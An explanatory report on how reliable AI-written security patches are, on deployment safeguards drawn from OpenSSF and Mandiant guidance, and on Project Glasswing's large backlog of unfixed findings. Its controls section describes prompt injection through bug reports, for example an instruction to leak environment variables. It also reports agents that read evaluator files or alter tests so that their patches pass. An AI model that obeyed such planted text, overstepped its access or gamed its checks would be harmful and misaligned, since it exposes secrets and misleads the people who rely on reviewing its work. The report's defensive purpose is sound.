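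Trail of Bits has better data on how often fixes written by people fail. After a security audit, its engineers check whether the client's patches resolve the problems they reported. In 236 audits between 2024 and 2026, 283 of 2,265 first fixes (12.5%) did not resolve the problem. These developers knew the software, had a detailed report and expected a review. The true failure rate may be higher, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake after an informal conversation, before the formal review.

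The closest figure in 1Password's data is the roughly 51.5% of patches that left the original vulnerability in place. This comparison doesn't show that agents fail four times as often as people, because Trail of Bits counted all kinds of audit findings, whereas 1Password chose bugs with complicated fixes and gave some agents bad advice. The audit figure also covers only incomplete fixes, so a patch that solved the reported problem but broke something else might not count as a failure.

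Trail of Bits also examined what happened to its own AI-written patches. By mid-September, maintainers had decided on 186 proposed changes from Patch the Planet:

| Decision | Proposed changes |
|---|---|
| Merged, with the original security fix | 91 |
| Merged after a security-related revision | 33 |
| Merged, but the records are unclear | 2 |
| Closed because other work replaced it | 36 |
| Closed for reasons of policy, process or scope | 14 |
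| Closed as a duplicate | 3 |
| Rejected on technical grounds | 4 |
| Closed for other or unclear reasons | 3 |

About two thirds of the proposals were merged, which is encouraging. But engineers directed the agents and checked the patches before submitting them, so the merge rate reflects the whole team's work and is weak evidence of how an agent would perform alone. The count of four technical rejections also understates the number of faulty patches, because a maintainer may replace a bad patch without formally rejecting it, much as the freenginx maintainer did.

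A merge also doesn't prove that a patch is good. In October, Trail of Bits reported 21 regressions (new defects in something that had worked before) among more than 130 merged changes, or about one for every six. Most were ordinary functional bugs, and none broke a security protection. Earlier, a patch stopped a crash in go-jose, a library for encrypted messages, but exposed an older gap that allowed messages with the wrong key length. The maintainers merged another change to close it.

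These figures show that a fair number of defects get past both an expert team and the maintainers. They don't establish whether the agents made matters better or worse, because nobody has searched for regressions as thoroughly in human patches to the same projects.

### The study's scholarship and the critics' interests

In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticises the study's scholarship. The study cites only 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, and claims there was very little earlier work. It also describes comments from three people in the industry as "peer review". Hussain lists several smaller mistakes, including an arithmetic error and a diagram without the markings its caption describes.

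The missing literature mattered, although none of this makes the 26% wrong. Hussain names Meta's AutoPatchBench as an obvious omission. AutoPatchBench compares each patched program with a correct version, which could have caught some of the mistakes that 1Password's graders missed.

The main parties have interests in the outcome. 1Password sells security products and used the study to launch its research unit. Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, whose model the study tested, and the paper criticised one of Trail of Bits' patches. All the paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, according to Hussain, who used to work there.

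These interests are a reason to check which numbers each side chose. Trail of Bits had reason to prefer the 86% figure, but it clearly stated the figure's limits and published evidence against its own patches. Because 1Password released its data, other researchers can repeat the calculation without trusting either company.

### The October revision

1Password published updates on October 26, 2026, but kept the main results from August. The 26.0%, 20.1% and 53.9% figures did not change, nor did the counts of 6,480 attempts and 400 exclusions.

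1Password has changed how it presents the study. In August, it promoted the study under the heading "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review". The post's title is now about how the quality of information affects patching, and includes the words "complex, novel vulnerabilities". 1Password also explains in the opening that the 26% covers prompts of mixed correctness. It has removed a sentence from August, quoted by SANS, that put the chance of a clean patch at "nearly 1 in 4" and called for review by a skilled engineer. The post still quotes Anthropic's advice to keep experts as the final reviewers.

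The new title addresses the complaint that readers would apply the 26% to all AI patches, as many probably did. CyberScoop's headline, *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, doesn't mention the complexity of the bugs, though the article does. The article also gives 47% as the rate of full success, but that is close to the total for the first two outcomes, so it seems to include patches that broke something else.

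The accounts of what the researchers expected also conflict. Mierczuk and colleagues wrote in the original paper that they expected models to fail, or to add new vulnerabilities, more than 30% of the time. They expected a success rate above 67%, according to the revised post. The results support the first prediction and contradict the second.

In its reply to critics, 1Password says it wanted to imitate plausible limits on developers, such as default settings, tight budgets and mistaken information. It concedes that these limits may have held the agents back, and proposes to study whether stronger verification would improve the results. Hoodlet co-wrote the original paper but not the updates.

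A test with better verification would be a useful next step, but it still wouldn't compare agents with people. Trail of Bits recommends having developers fix similar bugs with and without agents, and measuring both the quality of the first patch and the work needed to reach a correct one. Such a study would also test the paper's claim that reviewing an AI patch takes as much effort as writing one, and that effort matters more to a maintainer than a success rate does.

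## Putting a generated fix into production: guidance from OpenSSF and Mandiant

Some wrong patches get past both tests and experts, so an organisation that uses agents to fix its software also has to limit the damage those patches can do. Two sets of guidance from 2026 deal with this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the guide by Wheeler and other contributors in October. The guide keeps to general principles because advice about particular tools dates quickly (OpenSSF, 2026). *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives a blueprint, written in July for Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, whose customers had asked how to connect agents to their code safely.

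The OpenSSF and Mandiant guidance is mostly expert advice, and little research exists to check it against. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of language models in software security published between 2024 and mid-2026. Only two of the studies concerned deployment, and most relied on benchmarks or open-source projects instead of tests inside companies.

An organisation faces two separate risks. The agent may write a bad change, or it may do harm while it works, however good its patch is. A control against one risk often does nothing about the other. An agent in a perfectly sealed environment can still write a bad patch, and reading the patch won't reveal that the agent sent a password to a stranger. The main controls are these, in the order in which a fix meets them:

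| Control | Failure it is meant to stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | The agent reads or damages other systems | Bad patches |
| Least privilege | A hijacked agent uses its access elsewhere | Misuse of the access it needs for the job |
| No right to merge | An unchecked change goes straight into the product | Bad patches that a reviewer accepts |
| Independent tests | The patch leaves the flaw in place or breaks a feature | Anything the tests don't cover |
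| Named human approver | The patch passes the tests but is wrong for this program | Subtle errors, especially when many patches are waiting |
| Staged release | A bad update reaches every user at once | Rare or silent faults |
| Monitoring | Nobody notices a fault or a misbehaving agent | Harm that leaves no trace in the records |
| Rollback | A bad update stays in use | Damage already done |

### New flaws and incompatible upgrades

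The worry that generated fixes add new vulnerabilities dates from weaker models. In 2025, Amirali Sajadi and colleagues at Drexel University had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, fix ordinary bugs from the SWE-bench collection. Its patches introduced many more vulnerabilities than the developers' own fixes did. The team also tested agents, which were more likely to add vulnerabilities when they had more freedom. Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models add them. In the 1Password experiment, about 4.5% of the patches from newer models added a vulnerability.

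Many fixes involve no new patch. If the flaw is in a library, a package of code that somebody else maintains, the usual remedy is to upgrade to a version without it. Suppose a photo-sharing site uses the photo program's code as a library, and the maintainers fix the caption flaw only in version 3, which also renames `load`. If an agent changes only the version number, it removes the flaw, but the site can't open photos until someone updates every line that calls `load`. An upgrade also brings in every other change since the old version, which can be far more code than the fix.

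Endor Labs' *Introducing AURI Fix for Open Source* estimates that upgrades can safely fix only 10% of the open-source vulnerabilities in companies' code, and that companies could mitigate 82% by changing their own code. The photo site, for example, could check the length field before passing a file to the library. Endor Labs uses these figures to promote a repair product, so the figures need independent confirmation. The site's check is also a kind of symptom fix, because it works only if every file goes through it. It's still a sensible choice for a company that can't change the library and isn't ready for version 3.

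### Hostile instructions in code and bug reports

An agent that repairs software has to read text written by strangers, such as bug reports, code comments and library documentation. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. It works because models have no built-in way to distinguish data from instructions, as OpenSSF (2026) explains in a summary of a talk on securing agents.

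A stranger could report a bug in the photo program and add that anyone investigating it should first copy the computer's environment variables into the public discussion. These are settings that programs read when they start, and they often include passwords. A developer would find the request suspicious, but an agent might treat it as a normal step in reproducing the bug. Czarniak warns that hidden instructions could also tell an agent to ignore a vulnerability. An organisation should therefore treat even its own codebase as untrusted, since it probably contains third-party code that nobody there has read.

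The Gemini CLI flaw in the 1Password experiment was an example of prompt injection. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists prompt injection among the attacks that developers still need better defenses against.

Agents can also overstep without any attacker. In the Northwestern study, Claude Code read the evaluator's files, probably just looking for anything that might help. On a company's computer, the same habit could lead it to customer data or passwords.

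According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers make this worse by running agents with "auto-accept" on, so the agent acts without asking and has all of the developer's permissions.

### Isolation and narrow permissions

Both Czarniak and OpenSSF want agents to run in a sandbox. In Czarniak's design, each agent works in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files, and has no administrator rights there. If the agent invents a destructive command or follows a hostile instruction, the damage stays inside the container.

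Containers normally share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A kernel flaw might therefore let an agent escape the container, so NVIDIA recommends giving the sandbox a separate kernel. NVIDIA also advises developers to stop agents from reading files outside their working folder.

A permission prompt is a weaker control than a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes between a "permission gate", which requires approval for an action, and a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach. The gate works only if the software flags the action as risky and the person answers correctly, whereas the sandbox's limits don't depend on either. NVIDIA recommends fresh approval each time an agent needs to do something that its isolation would otherwise forbid, such as opening a network connection, because an action that was safe once may not be safe the next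 time. But people who see the same prompt many times a day are likely to stop reading it, so it is better to use the sandbox for most risks and prompts for a few serious actions. OpenSSF also recommends combining a sandbox with human approval for risky actions, along with a kill switch that stops the agent.

An agent has to fetch the code and submit its patch, so it can't be completely isolated. Under the principle of least privilege, it gets only the access it needs for those tasks. Czarniak recommends that each agent have its own account, linked to a person who is responsible for it, and credentials that expire quickly and work only for the project and branch (a separate working copy of the code) under review. An attacker who takes over the agent repairing the photo program then can't use it to change the company's payment system.

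*Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, from the industry coalition CoSAI, advises giving models read-only functions wherever possible. It also advises that no instruction in ordinary language should be able to change an agent's permissions, so that an attacker can't use a bug report to give the agent more access. NVIDIA recommends supplying passwords and other secrets through separate software, so that the agent never sees them and can't reveal them.

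OpenSSF's talk summary warns about agents that pass work to other agents without narrowing their access, which can leave an agent with a small task permitted to do much more. Czarniak points out that a plug-in can become harmful in an update after a company installs it, and recommends having people attack the whole system before it goes into use. Czarniak also wants agents to work with invented data in test environments, and contracts that prevent the model company from keeping any of the customer's code or findings.

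None of these sources measures how many attacks the controls stop. The case for the controls is still strong, because they limit what an agent can do even when its model behaves badly. The Northwestern team applied the same idea when it made the leaked answers inaccessible to its agents.

Even a well-isolated agent can produce a bad patch, so Czarniak would let agents in an automated build system propose changes but never merge them. The repository should enforce this by rejecting merges from the agent's account. Prompting the agent not to merge would be much weaker, because another instruction could override the prompt.

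### Tests that the agent does not control

When an agent proposes a patch, Czarniak's system automatically runs the regression tests and replays the original PoC. Replaying the PoC takes little effort and catches patches that plainly don't work. But passing these checks doesn't prove that the vulnerability is gone, as Czarniak claims it does. A company that follows the blueprint should add security and semantic validation, which exposed many bad patches on PatchBench.

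The tests also need to be partly independent of the agent. An agent that misunderstands a flaw may write a test based on the same misunderstanding. If it can edit existing tests, it may also change them until its patch passes, which is why Atlantis rejected patches that modified the contest's test programs.

OpenSSF similarly recommends identifying possible vulnerabilities in one step and confirming them in another, because an agent that does both at once often finds reasons to dismiss real ones. The same reasoning supports having a fresh agent try to break a patch, since that agent hasn't already concluded that the patch works. It may still miss some of the same problems as the agent that wrote the patch if both use the same model.

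OpenSSF also recommends turning every fixed vulnerability into a permanent check, such as a regression test, a rule for a code scanner or a fuzzing set-up. For the photo program, the new tests should include files with false lengths of 900 and 5,000, and a valid file with a date after the caption. These would catch all the mistakes in the earlier example, as well as the original flaw if another agent later reintroduced it while tidying the code.

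Automatic tests work best when failure is obvious. Czarniak distinguishes flaws with a "binary oracle", where the program either crashes or doesn't, from flaws that someone can judge only by knowing how the system should work. Suppose the photo site lets any visitor open private albums without crashing. If an agent's attack on the patched site fails, the patch may be good, or the agent may have built the attack badly. An attack could also crash an unrelated process, which the agent might report as a success. In Al-Maamari's study, too, patches for permission flaws were the most likely to pass every test without fixing the flaw.

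For this reason, Czarniak suggests concentrating agents on code where they can test their work reliably, such as C and C++ programs, where memory errors cause visible crashes. Login and identity systems are an exception. They are harder to test automatically, but Czarniak thinks the extra human effort is worthwhile because a flaw there can do so much damage.

The blueprint also separates small repairs from large ones. An agent in the developer's editor handles local fixes, such as making one database query safe, and the developer reads each fix before saving it to the project. The automated build system proposes wider repairs that affect several files. Limiting the editor's agent to small changes should mean fewer broken features, but small fixes may still not fit the rest of the code. In *Closing the Gap* (2024), a user study of an early tool of this kind, 75% of the proposed security fixes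 were unsuitable to apply unchanged, including some that worked but did not fit. Today's agents can search the whole project and run its tests, so that figure is mainly of historical interest.

Limits on the agent's time and attempts stop it from endlessly rewriting a test that can never succeed, which could cost a lot in model fees. Czarniak also recommends fixing the exact version of the model, because an update could change how the agent behaves even if the company has changed nothing. When the company has to move to a newer version, it should run the same tests on both.

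### What reviewers look for

Both sets of guidance require a person to approve a patch even after it passes the tests. Wheeler compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write a lot of simple code but don't know the local circumstances. A reviewer may know, for instance, that customers rely on an odd behaviour that no test covers. Mierczuk and colleagues warn that highly automated repair systems are currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known vulnerabilities. Many of the agents in their experiment worked under poor conditions, so it doesn't establish this for well-designed systems, but it does show why a person should check the patches.

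How well people do this job is less certain. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, November 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how people choose between patches. The researchers received 136 completed questionnaires and removed those from people who refused permission to use their answers or failed most of the attention checks. That left 79 master's students from three universities and 14 professionals from three companies.

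Each participant looked at four real vulnerabilities in Java projects: one that let a ZIP archive write files outside its folder, two that caused infinite loops, and one that let an XML document pull in private files. For each one, they read the affected code and two patches, rated both patches, picked the better one and explained why. They had 75 minutes in all.

GPT-4o had written one patch in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. The researchers then falsely told participants that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them change their choice. In two rounds, they told each participant that a person had written the chosen patch, and in the other two, that an AI had.

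| What participants heard about the patch they had chosen | All who switched | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| An AI wrote it | 32 of 186 (17.2%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |

The odds of switching were about three times as high when the chosen patch supposedly came from an AI. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the calculation treats each participant's four decisions as independent, which somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. The professionals showed no difference, but 28 decisions in each group are too few to rule one out. Most people kept their choice either way, and 73% of the second explanations didn't discuss who had written the patch.

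The experiment doesn't show how often reviewers approve bad patches. All eight patches had passed tests and a manual check, so someone who switched exchanged one good patch for another. Participants also had to choose one patch from each pair, whereas a real reviewer can reject a patch or ask for changes. The participants saw screenshots and couldn't run the code.

Their reasons for choosing a patch matter more for anyone relying on human approval. They mentioned security in 45% of their first explanations and how easy the code was to understand in 36%. Afterwards, 86% rated readability highly as an influence on their decisions, and 82% rated comments highly. These are good qualities in a patch, but a model can also write a wrong fix that is readable and clearly commented. The defensive patch to PHP, for example, is short and easy to follow.

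Professionals mentioned security in only 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because the researchers had told everyone that the patches passed the relevant tests. With only 14 professionals, this is only a possibility, but it is worrying because if reviewers relax when tests pass, review will be weakest for the bad patches that the tests can't detect.

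A company can make that less likely by giving the reviewer specific work to do. The reviewer could name the root cause before seeing the agent's explanation, then look for other code paths that reach it and check which valid inputs the patched program handles differently. Nobody in the experiment tried this, so its benefit is unproven. It would at least have directed a reviewer of the photo program's symptom fix to `load`, where the mistake is, rather than to the new line in `show`.

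### Releasing in stages and going back

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to Windows computers around the world all at once, affecting 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, so it read past the end of the list, much as `show` does. Because the software ran inside the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing before they could download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. The company later introduced staged releases for such updates.

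In a staged release, a company first sends an update to a small group of machines and watches for trouble before sending it to more. The CrowdStrike fault would have shown up almost immediately. Rarer faults need a larger first group. If a patch breaks one machine in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

```
chance of seeing it = 1 − 0.999^(machines in the first group)

  100 machines:   10%
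1,000 machines:   63%
3,000 machines:   95%
```

This assumes that the machines fail independently and that the first group resembles the rest. A company that starts with its own office computers may miss a fault that affects only old equipment in hospitals.

Staged release is a good defence against patches that break normal behaviour, the most common kind of wrong patch in Team Atlanta's 2026 experiment, but it does little against incomplete fixes. The photo program's symptom fix would run smoothly on every machine, since nobody in the first group to receive it is likely to open a file with a false length of 900. Mandiant's blueprint covers what to do when a bad patch gets through but does not include staged release, which is odd for guidance meant for companies with large systems.

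Czarniak recommends an automatic rollback to the last version known to work. With a security patch, however, that version contains the vulnerability. If the photo site installs the over-strict fix and then removes it because users can't open dated captions, the old flaw returns, and attackers can by then use the published patch to find it. The company should therefore have a temporary defence ready before it needs to roll back. It should also check that the old version can read any data saved by the new one.

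A company needs monitoring to know when to roll back a fix, and the monitoring also has to cover the agent. Czarniak recommends watching where the agent sends data and keeping records that nobody can alter, including the model version that proposed each fix, the test results and the name of the person who approved the merge. OpenSSF argues in its talk summary that the records should also show how the agent reached its decision, because investigators need more than the final result. A company can use these records to find every patch made by a faulty model version, though they won't prevent the first mistake.

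AI may help with some of this work. Chitraju and Pritom describe LogSage, a system that uses a language model to find out why automated builds and releases fail. Its developers evaluated it on about 1.07 million runs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and reported that more than 98% of the causes it identified were correct. That is an unusually large evaluation for this field, but LogSage only analyzes failures that have already been noticed, so it can't help when a patch leaves a vulnerability open without causing a failure.

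### When waiting is more dangerous than a bad fix

All these checks take time, and attackers may already be exploiting the flaw. Czarniak reports Mandiant's finding that the average time between a patch becoming available and the first attack has fallen to minus seven days, which means that the first attack comes, on average, a week before the patch. This average can include only vulnerabilities that somebody attacked, so it doesn't mean that every new flaw is an emergency.

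To decide what to fix first, Czarniak suggests scoring each flaw from 0 to 100 and offers these sample weights:

```
score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × exposure of the system + 0.4 × threat

Severe flaw (9.8 of 10), internal system, attack only theoretical:
    0.2 × 98 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 25    = 39.6
Moderate flaw (6.5), public site with customer data, under attack:
    0.2 × 65 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 100  = 93
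```

The moderate flaw comes first because attackers can reach it and are already using it. That ranking is sensible, but AI makes the threat value less useful. The value rises to 75 as soon as a PoC exists, and agents can now write PoCs for many of the flaws they find. If most flaws score at least 75, the threat value will mainly separate flaws under attack from all the others.

The score also says nothing about the risk of the fix. A rough comparison can include it. A review is worth the delay if:

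```
drop in the chance of a bad fix × cost of a bad fix
    is greater than
chance of an attack during the review × cost of an attack
```

Suppose a two-day review of a patch for the photo site would reduce the chance of an outage from 10% to 4%, and an outage would cost $200,000. The review would save $12,000 on average. If the chance of an attack in those two days is 0.1% and an attack would cost $3 million, waiting costs $3,000 on average, so the company should wait. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 5%, waiting costs $150,000 on average, so the company should release the patch and finish the review afterwards. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, but the two cases differ so much that rough estimates would often be enough.

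The comparison assumes that the patch stops the attack. Releasing a useless patch early gains nothing, so even in an emergency a company should run the automatic tests and start with a small group of machines. PatchBench's fuzzing took twenty minutes per flaw. Human review is usually the slowest step. OpenSSF notes that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. At the pace of the experts in the AI Cyber Challenge study, one person would need about eight weeks to review that many patches.

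A company can also protect the program temporarily without changing it. Czarniak recommends putting filters in front of public systems to reject malformed data before it reaches the application. For the photo site, a filter could refuse any upload whose length field exceeds the file's size. It wouldn't protect against bad files already on the site, and it would have to parse the format well enough not to block dated captions. But the company can deploy it within hours and remove it easily, and it stays in place if the patch is rolled back.

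## Project Glasswing: many vulnerabilities found, few recorded as fixed

Public records of Anthropic's Project Glasswing give some idea of how much faster AI finds vulnerabilities than people can fix them. The programme began on April 7, 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public for fear of misuse. Selected organisations used the model to search their own software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic used it to search open-source projects.

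The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026). About 50 organisations took part at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

Within about a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22. Outsiders can't check most of this because companies usually fix their own software privately. Mozilla, a partial exception, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older public model.

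### From finding to patch

Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and recorded how far each finding got. After the model reports a possible flaw, someone at one of six outside security firms, or occasionally at Anthropic, tries to reproduce it and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, they check whether a fix already exists and then report the flaw privately to the maintainers. Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to install it.

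Some maintainers ask for all of the model's reports at once. Anthropic then sends the reports without the outside assessment, so some may be false alarms.

The figures on May 22 were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings, of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Of these, judged real | 1,587 |
| High or critical findings disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
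| Of these, patched | 75 |

The assessors judged 90.6% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but agreed that only 62.4% were of high or critical severity. The 530 disclosed findings seem to include 175 that went straight to maintainers based only on the model's rating, so they are not just a subset of the 1,587.

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The 75 patched flaws were only 0.3% of all 23,019 findings, but most of those findings had never reached the maintainers, so that percentage makes them look far slower than they were. In May the longest queue was on Anthropic's side, with about 4,450 findings that the model rated high or critical still waiting for a person to assess them and another 827 confirmed ones waiting for disclosure.

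Maintainers also seem to have fixed the serious flaws first. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes the same day's totals across all severities as 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 patched. Subtracting the serious flaws leaves 1,066 lesser ones, of which 22, or about 2%, were patched.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of recorded patches. First, most reports were still within the 90-day window. Second, some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory (a public security notice), so Anthropic has to look for those fixes with Claude and probably misses some. Third, maintainers were already overloaded, and Anthropic's reports added to their work.

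The first reason has weakened with time. By November 2, Anthropic knew of 629 patches. Even if all of them fixed flaws disclosed by May, about 60% of those 1,596 flaws still had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the flaws may since have turned out to be duplicates, which would lower that share.

### Two counts of the fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published a much harsher assessment in November. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and calls this a "staggering failure".

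Garrity took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry contains a hash, a code computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. VulnCheck describes the ledger's 7,349 findings as "made public", which is misleading because readers can't even see which project has the flaw for most of them.

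Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's full breakdown:

```
Entries in the ledger                     7,349
  minus duplicates                        1,654
  minus withdrawn entries                   419
Remaining                                 5,276
  reported, not marked fixed              4,866
  not yet reported                          193
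  marked fixed                              217
```

Anthropic's summary dashboard (2026) has a different figure for the same date, the 629 patches mentioned above. This figure includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines most of the terms but doesn't explain when a ledger entry becomes "fixed". Perhaps Anthropic changes the status only when it publishes the flaw's details, which can be weeks after the patch.

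Whatever the cause, the ledger is a poor measure of recent progress. VulnCheck noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. The dashboard total rose by 208 during the two months in which VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes.

The share of flaws fixed depends on which count is divided by which total:

| Total used | 217 marked fixed | 629 patched | Problem with this total |
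|---|---|---|---|
| 37,966 findings | 0.6% | 1.7% | Most have had no human review, and maintainers have not heard of them |
| 7,349 ledger entries | 3.0% | 8.6% | Includes duplicates, withdrawn entries and 193 unsent reports |
| 5,276 remaining entries | 4.1% | 11.9% | Still includes the unsent reports |
| 5,087 findings reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% | Includes false alarms and very recent reports |

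The 12.4% is the best measure of what maintainers have done, since they can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The 1.7% is more useful for judging the whole programme, because a flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue is still open to attack. However, many of the 37,966 findings may not be real vulnerabilities, because Anthropic's count at this stage includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced.

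Both counts leave out fixes that partners made in their own code, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, and these may well outnumber the open-source fixes. Both can also miss fixes made without an advisory, although Anthropic's searches should catch some of them.

VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. A CVE doesn't prove that a fix exists, but projects often publish the two together. VulnCheck also says that attackers have exploited only two of the 442, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The low count is weak evidence for that, because the programme aims to get flaws fixed before attackers use them.

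Anthropic also deserves little credit for some of the patches. In June, VulnCheck found that maintainers seemed to have patched several flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. In a similar case, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

### Duplicates and the accuracy rate

The ledger marks 1,654 findings as "duplicate", meaning that each was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck sees these duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but the ledger normally lists flaws that were already known as "withdrawn". Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the description, since that changes the hash, so the 419 withdrawals are not all mistakes.

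Duplicate reports are still a problem for maintainers. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 reports directly to maintainers without outside review. In November, the dashboard showed 3,225. Anthropic says it had stopped counting duplicates and some reports it had withdrawn. Maintainers must therefore have received many reports of bugs that Anthropic had already reported to them.

VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's "true positive rate", the share of reviewed findings confirmed as real, which rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. The rate covers only the 6,376 findings that the outside firms reviewed, 17% of the total, and it includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. It indicates that the model rarely reports nonexistent bugs, but it doesn't measure how many of the bugs matter. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches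 a more reliable measure of impact.

### Schneier's criticism

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had objected to the lack of data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but he gave no evidence for this in the post.

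Anthropic had already explained in its May update that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. This is a good reason to withhold the descriptions, but without them outsiders have to take most of the figures on trust. The hashes can prove that Anthropic had written a particular description by a certain date, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

More evidence has come out since Schneier wrote, and the dashboard now lists dozens of named vulnerabilities. One, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. Most of the record is still not public. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic about VulnCheck's count but had received no reply by the time Poireault's article appeared.

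### What the reports cost maintainers

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had very little spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. The true average is probably higher, because this one can only include flaws that already had a patch.

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, wrote in his regular newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), that the project was receiving about ten new vulnerability reports a day in mid-October. They came from many people using AI tools, not only from Anthropic. Some of his readers suggested ignoring reports made with AI. Stenberg replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports are typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws.

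curl instead changed how it handles them. Since October 26, it has asked people to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. In Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, one reason is that outsiders can then help to assess a flaw and check that the fix is complete. Researchers with AI tools already search each published fix for omissions, and Stenberg would like them to do so before the release. The cost is that attackers can also read about the flaw before users have a fix. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so most of the project's security work is now public.

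Anthropic had meanwhile begun offering maintainers unreviewed reports on a larger scale. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports to projects that sign up. By then, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had managed to review only about 6,000.

curl joined at the end of October. On November 5, it received a single email with 45 reported vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. When VulnCheck wrote about them four days later, curl had published 34 of the 45 reports. It had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts on all 45:

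| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Curl declined to classify 40 of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, but 41 of the 45 described a real problem in the code. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks bugs were classified as vulnerabilities far too readily. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. About 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026 had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of these. Part of the difference is because curl recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

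These results are consistent with the 94.2%. The outside firms mainly judge whether a bug is real and start with the findings that look most serious, whereas Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low severity. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that, in a trial of an early version of the scanner, professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical and found only one invalid and 11 duplicates. The OpenSSL engineer Anton Arapov told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

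Other projects are also under strain. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused all its security work from September 17 to October 6 to give people a rest. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the assessing and patching of flaws in JavaScript software. The foundation still published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total so far.

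### Funding and help with assessment

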